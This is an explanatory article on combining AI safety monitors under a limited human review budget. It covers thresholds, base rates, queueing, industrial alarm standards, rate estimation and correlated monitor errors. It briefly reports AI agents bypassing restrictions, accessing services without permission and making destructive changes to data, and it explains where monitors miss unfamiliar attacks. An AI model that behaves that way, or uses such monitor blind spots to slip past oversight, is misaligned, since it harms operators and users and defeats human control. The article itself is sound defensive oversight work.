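# Rules for combining several safety monitors under a limited human review budget

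## Monitors, verdicts and the four ways to combine them

Companies that build or run AI systems use automatic checks, called *monitors*, to watch what those systems do. A monitor reads an AI system's inputs, outputs, actions or internal activity and gives a score or a verdict. Operators often run several monitors over the same traffic, since the best ones may cost too much to run everywhere and one may catch what another misses. The operator then needs a rule that combines the separate verdicts into one decision about whether a person should review the case.

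That decision concerns one *case* at a time. Depending on the system, a case may be a session, a conversation or a tool call (a single action by an AI agent, such as running a command). An *alarm* is a case that the rule sends to a human reviewer.

Reviewers can read only a small fraction of the cases. The AI company Anthropic runs two language-model monitors over samples of its internal traffic. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of the company's own account, a second stage filters out false positives and leaves researchers about 50 trajectories (step-by-step records of an agent's work) to read each week. The rule for combining monitors determines which cases reviewers read, and so which harmful cases go unread.

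### Four kinds of monitor

The cheapest kind, apart from simple fixed rules, reuses work that the AI system has already done. As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, its activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). A *probe* is a small model that developers train to separate harmful from harmless text using those numbers alone. The simplest version, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, take as their starting point, is a weighted sum:

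score = σ(w · x + b)

Here x stands for the activations, w for the probe's learned weights, b for a learned constant, and σ for a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The probe produces such a score at every token. One odd token can raise the score for no good reason, so during training the team averages the sums over a sliding window of tokens before applying σ. Probes add almost no cost. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) estimates that its best probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model.

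A *trained classifier* is a separate model that learns from labelled examples. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes how the company writes a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language about what the AI system may help with, and generates synthetic training examples from it. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making "Schedule 1" chemicals, the warfare agents and precursors that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most tightly. The classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues trained this way are small language models. They evaluate an answer together with the question that prompted it, a batch of tokens at a time, while the main model is still writing.

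The third kind of monitor needs no training of its own. An operator writes instructions for a general-purpose *language model*, appends the transcript and takes the model's answer as the verdict. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor of this kind in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Before the agent runs a risky command, a Claude model compares the command and the user's messages with more than twenty blocking rules, such as those against mass deletion of cloud storage and disabling logs. A flag here blocks the command instead of calling a reviewer, but the same arithmetic applies. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans, as *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced. Language-model monitors are flexible but expensive. Kramár and colleagues note that using a model as capable as the monitored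 one to check every interaction could double the cost of the service.

*Fixed rules* involve no learning. Auto mode has a list of tools that cannot change anything, such as file search, and lets calls to those tools through without further checks. Web security has relied on fixed rules for much longer. *Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026) compared the OWASP Core Rule Set, a public collection of patterns typical of attacks on websites, with trained detectors and language models.

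### From a score to a verdict

The operator turns a monitor's score into a verdict by picking a *threshold*. A score at or above the threshold counts as "suspicious", so a case that scores 0.83 is suspicious if the threshold is 0.8 but not if it is 0.9.

Operators can set a threshold by deciding how many harmless cases they are willing to flag. Cunningham and colleagues set some of their thresholds so that the classifier would flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot use. Another method is to weight each kind of error by how serious it is. Kramár and colleagues, whose monitors look for requests to help with cyberattacks, searched for the threshold with the lowest weighted average of error rates. They gave the rate of false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50 and the rate of missed attacks a weight of 5. False alarms on harmless security questions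 that resemble attacks had a weight of only 2, because the team could accept flagging those questions occasionally.

A language model that answers only yes or no has no threshold to adjust, but changing its instructions can have a similar effect. The first check in auto mode ends with an instruction to err on the side of blocking. Anthropic found that this check flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees and missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions in a set of 52, which is too small to give a precise miss rate. The company can accept that many false alarms at this stage because a slower check reviews every flag before anything happens.

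### Four outcomes and two rates

A monitor's verdict has four possible outcomes. Flagging a harmful case is a true positive, and letting it through is a false negative, or miss. Flagging a harmless case is a false positive, and letting it through is a true negative.

Two rates describe how a monitor performs. The *catch rate* is the share of harmful cases that it flags, also called the true positive rate, recall or sensitivity. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags, also called the false positive rate or one minus specificity. The two rates have different denominators, which matters below. A combination of monitors also has a catch rate and a false-alarm rate.

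Both rates vary from one setting to another. When Kramár and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as a monitor, it flagged 0.3% of short ordinary requests but 14% of short, harmless questions about security. The same monitor with the same instructions would have quite different false-alarm rates for a bank's programmers and a security firm's.

Lowering the threshold raises both rates, because the monitor flags more harmful cases and more harmless ones. The *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic) plots the catch rate on the vertical axis against the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis as the threshold moves from one extreme to the other. It begins at the bottom left, where the monitor flags nothing and both rates are zero, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything and both are 100%. The diagonal between those corners shows the results of flagging at random. For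 example, flagging a random half of all cases catches half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. A useful monitor has to lie above the diagonal.

The coin also shows why a good ROC curve has no dips. An operator with two thresholds can choose between them for each case by flipping a weighted coin, and so reach any point on the straight line that joins them. Where the curve falls below that line, the monitor does worse than a random mixture of its own settings. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) uses this as a sanity check on systems that detect break-ins to computer networks.

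### One day of traffic

All the rules use the same example. An AI service handles 100,000 cases a day, and 10 of them are harmful. The *base rate*, the share of all cases that are harmful, is 0.01%, or one in 10,000. Three monitors check these cases. Monitor A has a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, monitor B has 60% and 1%, and monitor C has 50% and 5%.

These numbers are invented, but the base rate is plausible. Anthropic reports that its internal monitoring caught Claude Opus 5 trying to bypass restrictions or access services without permission in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. It gives the same upper bound for misbehaviour by the later Claude Mythos 5.1. Both figures count only what the monitors caught, so the true rates may be higher.

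Suppose that the operator uses A alone. It flags 8 of the 10 harmful cases. It also flags 1% of the other 99,990, which makes about 1,000 false alarms. A reviewer who opens one of the day's 1,008 alarms has a chance of about 0.8% of finding anything wrong. This share, harmful cases among all alarms, is the *precision*. Writing p for the base rate, it is:

precision = (p × catch rate) / (p × catch rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate)

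| Monitor used alone | Harmful cases flagged | Harmful cases missed | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | about 1,000 | 0.8% |
| B | 6 | 4 | about 1,000 | 0.6% |
| C | 5 | 5 | about 5,000 | 0.1% |

Most people find these precisions surprisingly low for monitors that sound decent, because of the base-rate fallacy. We judge a test by how often it is right about each kind of case and forget that one kind is much more common than the other. Axelsson gives the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

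Axelsson then applied the same formula to a small, hypothetical computer installation with 100,000 events a day and 2 intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 100 false alarms a day, precision would fall to about 2%. These figures rest on assumptions, but the conclusion does not depend on their exact values. When harmful events are this rare, the false-alarm rate limits how useful a detector can be. Kisielewicz and colleagues still cite the paper for this point in their 2026 study of web attacks.

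Monitor A's precision depends much more on its false-alarm rate than on its catch rate. Raising the catch rate from 80% to 100% would raise precision only from 0.8% to 1%. Keeping the catch rate at 80% and cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise precision to about 7%. For half of all alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to roughly 0.008%. The useful part of the ROC curve is a thin strip at its left edge, so Axelsson cut off the horizontal axis at 5% in one plot and at 0.01% in another.

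Precision isn't enough on its own, because an operator could raise it by flagging only the most blatant case of the day and missing the other nine. Overall accuracy is a worse guide, since a monitor that never flagged anything would be right on 99.99% of these cases. Kramár and colleagues give the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the miss rate. Because these weights apply to rates, they don't make each false alarm ten times worse than a miss. With one harmful case in 10,000, a percentage point on the false-alarm rate is 1,000 cases a day, while a percentage point on the miss rate is a tenth of a case. Per case, the weights therefore make one missed attack about as bad as 1,000 false alarms.

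A flag also helps only if someone acts on it. The *end-to-end catch rate* is the share of harmful cases that the monitors flag and a reviewer then examines and correctly recognises. If a team has time for 100 of A's 1,008 alarms and picks them at random, it will on average open fewer than one harmful case a day, although A flagged eight. The *review budget* is the number of alarms that people can examine properly in a given time, and every rule for combining monitors must stay within it.

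### Four rules

For example, a user might ask a coding agent to tidy up a storage folder, and the agent might delete a backup that other teams rely on. If monitors A and C flag the session but monitor B does not, the rule for combining their verdicts determines whether a reviewer hears of it.

Under an *OR-rule*, a case becomes an alarm if any monitor flags it. The deleted backup goes to a reviewer, and would have gone there even if only C had flagged it.

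An *AND-rule* raises an alarm only if every monitor flags the case. B did not flag the session, so nobody reviews it. A *k-of-n rule* raises an alarm if at least k of the n monitors flag the case. The OR-rule is a k-of-n rule with k = 1, and the AND-rule is one with k = n. A two-out-of-three rule would send the backup case to a reviewer.

With a *weighted threshold*, the operator gives some monitors more weight than others, adds up the weights of those that flag the case, and raises an alarm if the total is high enough. Suppose A has a weight of 3, B has 2 and C has 1, and an alarm requires a total of 4. Flags from A and C would raise an alarm, but flags from B and C would not. The operator can also add up the monitors' weighted scores instead of their yes-or-no verdicts, so that a score just under B's own threshold still adds to the total.

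A *cascade* runs the monitors in sequence. The first uses little compute and runs on every case, while later ones use more and run only on the cases that earlier ones pass on. If C came first and A second, C would pass on the session with the deleted backup, A would flag it too, and a reviewer would get it. A would not run on the cases that C had cleared, which saves compute. Anthropic used a cascade when it searched about 481 million transcripts for incidents in which its models had reached the open internet. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses, picked out 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, and a Claude model reviewed only those.

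## Working out how many alarms reviewers can handle

An operator can calculate its review budget from staff hours. If five reviewers each work six hours a day and read ten cases an hour, they complete 5 × 6 × 10 = 300 reviews a day. The example service handles 100,000 cases a day, so reviewers can read 0.3% of them.

That share limits the false-alarm rate. With N cases a day, a base rate of p and a budget of B reviews, the alarms fit the budget if:

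N × p × catch rate + N × (1 − p) × false-alarm rate ≤ B

Only 10 of the 100,000 cases are harmful, so catching all of them would take 10 of the 300 reviews. The other 290 are available for false alarms, which allows a false-alarm rate of 290/99,990, or 0.29%. Monitor A has a false-alarm rate of 1%, so it raises more than three times as many alarms as the team can read. If traffic doubles and the operator hires no more reviewers, the permitted rate falls by about half.

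The least certain number here is the rate of ten cases an hour. A reviewer might judge a single tool call in a minute but need forty minutes for an agent session that lasted all afternoon. The operator should time real reviews and use the mean, because the median barely reflects the few long cases that take up much of the day.

### What else takes up the hours

The figure of 300 holds only if reviewers do nothing except read each alarm once. When a case looks harmful, someone has to find out what the agent or user affected and whether the same thing happened elsewhere. Doubtful cases need a second opinion. Operators may also mix in test cases with known answers to check that reviewers still recognise harmful ones, and these take as long to read as real cases.

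Suppose one alarm in ten gets a second reading, the operator adds one test case for every twenty alarms, and five cases a day each need an hour of follow-up. Each alarm takes 6.9 minutes on average instead of six, and follow-up takes five of the 30 hours. The remaining 25 hours are enough for about 217 alarms a day.

### Why the planned load must stay below capacity

Even 217 is too many to plan for, because alarms do not arrive evenly. A reviewer with nothing to do at ten o'clock cannot save that time for the cluster of alarms that arrives at noon. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the size of the effect. In its simplest model, one reviewer takes alarms in order of arrival, the alarms come at random moments, and review times vary randomly around an average. The average time from the alarm to the end of the review is then:

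average time in the system = average review time / (1 − u)

The average time from an alarm to the end of its review is the review time divided by 1 − u, where u is the share of the reviewer's capacity that the alarms use. With six-minute reviews and 80% use, the average is 6/0.2 = 30 minutes, of which 24 are waiting. At 95% use it is two hours. At 100% the queue keeps growing.

| Share of capacity in use | One reviewer | Five reviewers sharing one queue |
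|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 80% | 30 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour | 15 minutes |
| 95% | 2 hours | 27 minutes |
| 99% | 10 hours | 2 hours |

Five reviewers who share a queue do much better, since whoever is free takes the next alarm, but this requires them to work at the same time. If all five work the same six hours, an alarm that arrives just after they leave waits 18 hours. If they stagger their shifts to cover day and night, usually only one reviewer is on duty, and the one-reviewer column is more accurate.

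Real queues also differ from the model. If every review took exactly six minutes, the average wait for one reviewer at 95% use would drop to about an hour. Bursts of alarms make waits longer. For example, a faulty update to one monitor might add 100 alarms in a morning. Five reviewers at 80% use can handle ten extra alarms an hour, so they would clear the backlog in ten working hours. At 95% use they can handle only 2.5 extra an hour and would need 40 hours, which is nearly seven working days.

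The right level of use depends on how long a case can safely wait, and no formula picks it. If the operator settles on 80% and keeps the allowances for second readings, tests and follow-up, the budget is about 165 alarms a day, little more than half of the original 300. Completing 300 on the same terms would take around 49 hours of reviewers' time a day, or eight to nine people, instead of 30 hours.

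### Blocking an action and reviewing it afterwards

A coding agent can delete a backup in seconds, and a reviewer might not open the session until two hours later. If the storage service keeps deleted files for a day, the delay does little damage because someone can still restore the backup. If the deletion is permanent, the reviewer can only stop it from happening again.

The operator can avoid the wait by letting a monitor block the action without asking anyone, as Claude Code's auto mode does. A false alarm then interrupts the user but takes no reviewer time. Holding the action until a person approves it also prevents the harm, but the user has to wait while it is in the queue, and half an hour is a long pause in the middle of a coding task.

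Process plants such as refineries have long used both approaches. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguishes alarms from trips and interlocks. An alarm signals that a person needs to act. A trip detects that the plant has left its safe limits and automatically acts to restore a safe state. An interlock stops an operator or control system from taking a dangerous action, so it is the closest equivalent of blocking a command.

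HSE also says that, in a well-designed system, engineers typically assume an operator will fail to take the correct action one time in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, they may assume one in a hundred, but no better. These figures are for plant operators, so they can't be assumed to hold for people reviewing AI actions. If reviewers misjudged one in ten of the harmful cases monitor A flagged, its 80% catch rate would fall to 72% end to end, even if they had time to read every alarm. It makes sense to block the few kinds of action that are both fast and irreversible, and to use the review budget on cases where a late judgement is still useful.

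### Alarm limits for plant operators

Engineers have spent decades working out how many alarms one person in a control room can handle. Their limits come mainly from three documents. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA) first published its guide, EEMUA 191, in 1999 and released a fourth edition in December 2024, according to Plant & Works Engineering's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024). ISA-18.2 is an American standard, the International Society of Automation's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016). IEC 62682 is the international counterpart to ISA-18.2, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022) published its second edition. EEMUA describes both standards as aligned with its guide, so the similar numbers in all three are not independent evidence.

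*Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), from the Institution of Chemical Engineers' IChemE Safety Centre, collects the targets from the editions current at the time. They apply to one console, the part of the plant that a single operator is responsible for.

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes, steady operation | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes, after an upset | 10 or fewer | more than 20 |
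| Share of time in an "alarm flood" | under 1% | over 2.5% |

A flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five.

The steady-state target is based on how long one alarm takes to handle. IChemE Safety Centre assumes that an operator needs an average of ten minutes to assess the situation, correct it and see the process recover before the next alarm. The consultancy exida quotes the same reasoning from ISA-18.2, which includes the time to detect an alarm, diagnose the problem, respond and check that the response worked. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering calculates that one alarm every ten minutes is about 150 a day, which leaves time for the operator's other duties, and that two every ten minutes is about 300 a day, the "maximum manageable". The limit is higher after an upset because alarms become the operator's main work and one response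 can deal with several of them.

Upsets need a separate limit because averages hide peaks. Chemical Engineering gives an example with an average of 16.5 alarms an hour, just under the 18 that would call for action. A timeline of the same data shows long periods when the rate was unacceptable.

Experiments have only partly tested these limits. In Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, Strobhar and Harvey describe two experiments that a consortium of plant companies and equipment makers commissioned from Louisiana State University. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room* (Uhack, 2010) reports the first in full. In that experiment, 39 volunteers ran a simulated pipeline at rates between one and 20 alarms per ten minutes. Response times did not differ at one, two, five and ten alarms, but were clearly slower at 20.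 The volunteers were students, and each run lasted only ten minutes.

Buddaraju (2011), in *Performance of control room operators in alarm management*, tested 25 professional pipeline and refinery operators in one-hour runs at rates of 15 to 30 alarms per ten minutes. Their response times rose significantly between 25 and 30 alarms per ten minutes. Strobhar and Harvey report average response times of 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest. At the highest rate, a new alarm arrives every 20 seconds, so operators who took almost 26 seconds for each fell behind. They kept up with the urgent alarms by spending less time on low-priority ones.

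Strobhar and Harvey conclude that the published limits are conservative, but their participants had no other work to do, so the results are an upper bound. They also point out that an alarm rate means little unless one knows what else the operator has to do. The same is true for a reviewer who also has follow-up work and test cases.

Many workplaces exceed the limits. Strobhar and Harvey cite a survey of 37 consoles that averaged 2.3 alarms per ten minutes in normal operation. *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (Schliemann-Haug, Hemmingsen and Kloch, 2025) analysed more than 40 million logged events from the machinery of 11 ships, and every ship exceeded ten alarms in at least one ten-minute period. The lowest peak was 21, and one cruise ship reached 2,976. The paper cautions that the standard was written mostly for continuously staffed control rooms, while some of these ships leave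 theirs unattended for hours.

In one ship's logs, the ten most frequent alarms made up 90% of the total. An engineer described colleagues taking turns to sit and mute alarms from the spa pool. IChemE Safety Centre recommends fixing the most frequent alarms first, because this removes a lot of the load for little effort. An AI operator may similarly find that one harmless internal script sets off a large share of its false alarms. Correcting the monitor that flags the script could free more time than hiring another reviewer.

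### The explosion at Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires damaged the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. A lightning storm had disturbed the plant that morning. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* reports that a control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing into a vessel but could not get out. The screens gave operators no overview of the process, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

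HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* describes a barrage of alarms in the five hours before the accident. HSE's investigation report records 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, for two operators. That is 250 per ten minutes, whereas the later standards allow ten per operator. If the two had divided the alarms equally, each would have had less than five seconds per alarm. The professionals in Buddaraju's simulator needed 19 seconds even at the lowest alarm rate.

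HSE found that the number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. It also blamed poor maintenance and a plant change that nobody had properly assessed, so fewer alarms alone might not have prevented the explosion. But five seconds per alarm is too little time for an operator to work out that a valve is shut when the screen shows it open.

### How far the comparison with AI review holds

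At ten cases an hour, a reviewer handles about 1.7 alarms per ten minutes, which is between the target and the maximum for plant operators. This is a coincidence, because the plant figures include the time a temperature or pressure takes to recover and leave most of the operator's day for other work. One company that exida describes regarded 10% of working time spent on alarms as good, whereas a reviewer may spend all of their time on them.

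The tasks differ too. An operator has to act on a plant alarm within minutes, and HSE's principles require each alarm to have a defined response and to leave enough time for it. The instruments then show whether the action worked. A reviewer has to judge what an agent or user was doing, often from a long transcript, and may never learn whether the judgement was right. A plant can get worse while an alarm goes unanswered, but a reviewer's case will usually be the same an hour later. After an upset, hundreds of plant alarms may share one cause, and an operator who finds it can deal with them together. Most of a reviewer's alarms come from unrelated cases, so each has to be read separately.

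EEMUA considers much of its guide usable in other sectors "with appropriate interpretation", and the IChemE Safety Centre advises other industries to calibrate the numbers for themselves. For AI review, the method is more transferable than the numbers. An operator can measure how long reviewers take to handle an alarm, set one limit for ordinary days and another for bursts, and track peak as well as average alarm rates. It can also adopt HSE's rule that a system should not present more alarms than people can act on, unless it ranks them so the most important stand out.

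### Letting the rule set the load

IT Brief UK reported figures that OpenAI gave in March 2026 for the monitoring of its internal coding agents. In five months, the system had monitored tens of millions of trajectories and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, which went to the company's safety and security teams. That is around seven alerts a day from more than 100,000 trajectories, or fewer than one in 10,000. Many of the alerts came from employees deliberately testing the system. At this volume, one reviewer could spend most of an hour on each alert. These figures do not measure how many harmful trajectories the system missed.

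The example service is about as busy, but its monitors raise far more alarms. If its operator picks a monitor first and counts the alarms later, the monitor determines the workload and most alarms go unread. When reviewers read a random selection, the catch rate falls in proportion:

end-to-end catch rate = catch rate × (review budget / number of alarms)

This formula applies when there are more alarms than reviews, and it assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful case they open. With the full 300 reviews a day, the three monitors would perform as follows:

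| Monitor used alone | Alarms a day | Share read | Harmful cases flagged | Harmful cases read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,008 | 30% | 8 | 2.4 |
| B | 1,006 | 30% | 6 | 1.8 |
| C | 5,005 | 6% | 5 | 0.3 |

Monitor C flags almost as many harmful cases as B, but reviewers would reach only about one of those cases every three days. Reading faster wouldn't help much, because getting through all of A's alarms in 30 hours would leave less than two minutes for each, and reviewers would overlook more of the harmful ones.

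The operator does better by raising A's threshold until it flags only 300 cases a day. The monitor will then catch fewer than eight harmful cases, but if it still catches five, reviewers will read all five instead of an average of 2.4. Reading a random 30% of A's alarms is equivalent to randomly mixing A's current setting with flagging nothing, and a good ROC curve never falls below such a mixture. So for the same number of reviews, a higher threshold catches at least as many harmful cases, and usually more. Reviewing the highest-scoring 300 of A's 1,008 alarms has the same effect as raising the threshold.

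## Measuring each monitor and how far their errors overlap

To reduce monitor A to 300 alarms a day, the operator has to find the threshold that gives a false-alarm rate of about 0.29%. The operator can only estimate that rate from a sample, and estimating such a low rate accurately requires a large sample.

### Estimating a very low false-alarm rate

The accuracy of the estimate depends almost entirely on how many false alarms turn up in the sample. If they are rare and unrelated to each other, a count of k has a standard deviation of about √k. A 95% interval extends about two standard deviations either way, so as a share of the estimate:

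relative error ≈ ±1.96 / √k

With 100 false alarms the error is about ±20%. At a rate of 0.3%, it takes some 33,000 harmless cases to see that many.

| False alarms seen | Relative error | Harmless cases needed at 0.3% | Harmless cases needed at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±62% | 3,300 | 100,000 |
| 25 | ±39% | 8,300 | 250,000 |
| 100 | ±20% | 33,000 | 1 million |
| 400 | ±10% | 133,000 | 4 million |

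For the example service, 20% of 290 false alarms is 58 a day, which take nearly six hours to read. The formula is only rough in the top row, because the interval for such a small count is lopsided, running from about half the estimate to nearly double.

An operator can estimate a monitor's false positive rate by running it over a random sample of 33,000 cases from ordinary traffic and having reviewers read only the 100 or so it flags. At a base rate of one in 10,000, the sample contains about three harmful cases, so the operator can initially treat all of it as harmless. The reviewers then remove the few harmful cases from the flagged set.

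The formula fails when false alarms come in clumps. If a single internal script causes 60 of the 100, the sample contains far less information than 100 independent false alarms would, and next week's rate depends on whether the script is still running. A sample from several weeks and many users is more reliable than the same number of cases from one afternoon.

Sometimes a monitor raises no false alarms in the sample. If its true false-alarm rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n harmless cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, and it means that after no false alarms in n cases, one can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. A monitor that flags none of 1,000 harmless cases could still have a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, enough to use up the whole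 review budget. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes 30,000 harmless cases without a false alarm.

### Catch rates from a few dozen harmful cases

The same arithmetic applies to catch rates, but harmful cases are much harder to find. Reviewers see only what the monitors flag, and Monitor A misses two harmful cases a day among about 99,000 unflagged ones. A team that used its entire daily budget of 300 reviews on random unflagged cases would find one missed harmful case about every five and a half months.

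Operators therefore measure catch rates on past incidents and invented cases, often only a few dozen in total. Claude Code's auto mode missed nine (17%) of the 52 dangerous actions in Anthropic's set, so the 95% interval for its catch rate on such actions runs from roughly 70% to 91%. Estimating a catch rate of 80% to within five percentage points would take about 250 harmful cases. By the rule of three, a monitor that catches all 30 test cases may still miss up to 10% of similar ones.

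### New kinds of attack

These intervals account only for sampling error. They apply to future attacks only if those attacks resemble the ones in the test, and attackers have no reason to limit themselves to similar attacks.

Kisielewicz and colleagues measured how well detectors catch unfamiliar kinds of attacks on websites. They sorted attacks into seven families and held out one at a time, training detectors on the other six and testing them on the one held out. Each detector could pass on up to 5% of harmless requests to a slower check. One detector was ModernBERT, a small language model. It passed on nearly all path traversal attacks, which try to reach files outside a website's own folder, when its training had included similar attacks. With that family held out, it passed on between 50% and 81% of the same attacks, depending on the training run. An operator who trained the detector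 once and tested it only on familiar attacks would have missed both the drop and the variation between runs.

Invented attacks can also mislead if they share a superficial feature that ordinary traffic lacks. The public collection that the team started from sent every attack in the same request format, so a simple classifier could separate these requests from ordinary traffic perfectly by format alone. After the team moved the attacks into real requests, the same classifier did no better than chance. Invented agent sessions could have the same flaw, for instance if every harmful one takes place in a folder with the same made-up name.

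Testing a monitor on a harmless twin of each attack helps to show whether it is detecting the attack itself. Kisielewicz and colleagues made such twins by replacing the attack in each request with a legitimate value, then gave them to Jev, a commercial model that answers questions about a text with a probability. Jev still flagged 37% of the twins, so part of its apparent skill came from recognising what attack requests usually look like.

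Jev did well on all seven held-out families, but its undisclosed training data may have included them. It also caught all nine attacks the team tried that became public after its release. That is encouraging, but still compatible with a miss rate of up to 28%. (The rule of three gives 33% because it overestimates in very small samples.) An operator with several kinds of known attack can at least repeat the hold-out test and plan around the worst result instead of the average.

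### What a score means

A monitor is *calibrated* if its scores match how often cases with those scores are harmful. For example, 90% of the cases it scores at 0.9 are harmful. Raw scores are rarely calibrated in deployment, even when they look like probabilities.

One reason a classifier's score can differ from the chance of harm is that the mix of cases in training differs from the mix in use. Suppose a classifier is trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases and is perfectly calibrated on that mix. A score of 0.9 is then nine times as common among harmful cases as among harmless ones. In the example service, harmless cases outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to one, so a case with that score has only about a 0.09% chance of being harmful. Correcting the scores for the service's mix would lower them but leave the cases ranked in the same order.

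Correcting for the base rate doesn't fix a monitor's scores on attacks it doesn't recognise, and neither does using labelled cases to fit a curve that converts scores into probabilities. Even after Kisielewicz and colleagues recalibrated ModernBERT's scores on familiar attack families, it gave between 37% and 60% of the held-out path traversal attacks a less than 5% probability of being malicious.

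Language models also have their own grading habits. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) compared 16 of them as monitors on 2,904 trajectories. Apollo had a language model insert failures, such as an exposed password or an unauthorised deletion, into real coding sessions. Each monitor then read the whole session with a rubric for one of five kinds of failure and scored the failure's severity from 1 to 10.

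In one session, a user asked an agent to fix a bug and write tests, and the agent ran a full production pipeline that made hard-to-reverse changes to live data. In another, an agent saved a website token in a configuration file, but tokens of that type are public by design.

| Scorer | Production pipeline | Public token |
|---|---|---|
| Reference score | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
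| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

With a threshold of 7 for every model, GPT-5.5 would flag both sessions and Opus 4.8 would flag neither. At a threshold of 5, Opus 4.8 would flag the first session but not the second. Its ranking of the whole set also came closest to the reference, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean an identical order), so flagging neither session at 7 does not make it the worse monitor.

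Averaging the scores of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 raised the correlation to 0.91, and adding Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.92. Asking one model several times helped less, since repetition cancels the random variation in a model's scores but not its tendency to score harshly or leniently. Apollo Research chose these combinations using the same data it scored them on, so the gains are upper limits.

In this study, "calibration" means how close a model's score is to a reference severity score, not to a probability of harm. The reference scores came from a separate set of language models that were told which failure had been inserted. Apollo Research adjusted that process until its own reviewers agreed with 99 of 100 scores. The study therefore supports the claim that models grade differently more strongly than the claim that any one of them grades correctly.

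An operator can compare scores from different monitors by converting each score to the share of harmless cases that score at least as high. If one monitor gives an 8 or more to one harmless case in 1,000 and another gives it to one in 20, an 8 from the first is much more unusual. This conversion needs only ordinary traffic, which is plentiful. It doesn't show how many harmful cases reach the same score, so the operator has to estimate that from the few known harmful cases.

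### When two monitors make the same mistakes

A second monitor is useful to the extent that it errs on different cases from the first. The simplest assumption is *conditional independence*, which means that among harmful cases, knowing one monitor's verdict doesn't help predict the other's, and the same is true among harmless cases. The operator has to check each group separately, because any two useful monitors respond to harm and will therefore agree more often than chance across all traffic.

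If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of a group that each monitor flags, independence means that both flag a share of p₁ × p₂. In general there is a correction:

share that both flag = p₁p₂ + c

The correction c is the *covariance*. It is positive when the monitors tend to flag the same cases and zero when they are independent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the same formula for the errors that two models share, and write the covariance in terms of the correlation ρ, which runs from −1 to 1:

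c = ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

A positive covariance c also increases the share of cases that neither monitor flags, which is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + c. Among harmful cases, this is the share that both monitors miss.

Suppose the operator runs monitors A and B on 200 known harmful cases. These counts are invented, and the numbers in brackets are the counts we would expect if the two monitors' errors were independent.

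| Harmful cases | B flags | B misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 110 (96) | 50 (64) | 160 |
| A misses | 10 (24) | 30 (16) | 40 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

Both monitors flag the same 55% of harmful cases, instead of the 48% expected if their errors were independent, so the covariance is 0.07 and the correlation is about 0.36. They jointly miss 15% instead of 8%. B catches 60% of all harmful cases but only 25% (10 of 40) of those that A misses, which are the cases the operator wanted a second monitor to catch.

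The operator then runs both on 100,000 harmless cases, about a day's traffic.

| Harmless cases | B flags | B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 300 (10) | 700 (990) | 1,000 |
| A passes | 700 (990) | 98,300 (98,010) | 99,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Here the covariance is only 0.0029 and the correlation about 0.29, yet the number of harmless cases flagged by both monitors is 30 times what independence predicts. When false positive rates are this low, even a modest correlation makes the covariance much larger than the product of the two rates, which is the overlap expected under independence.

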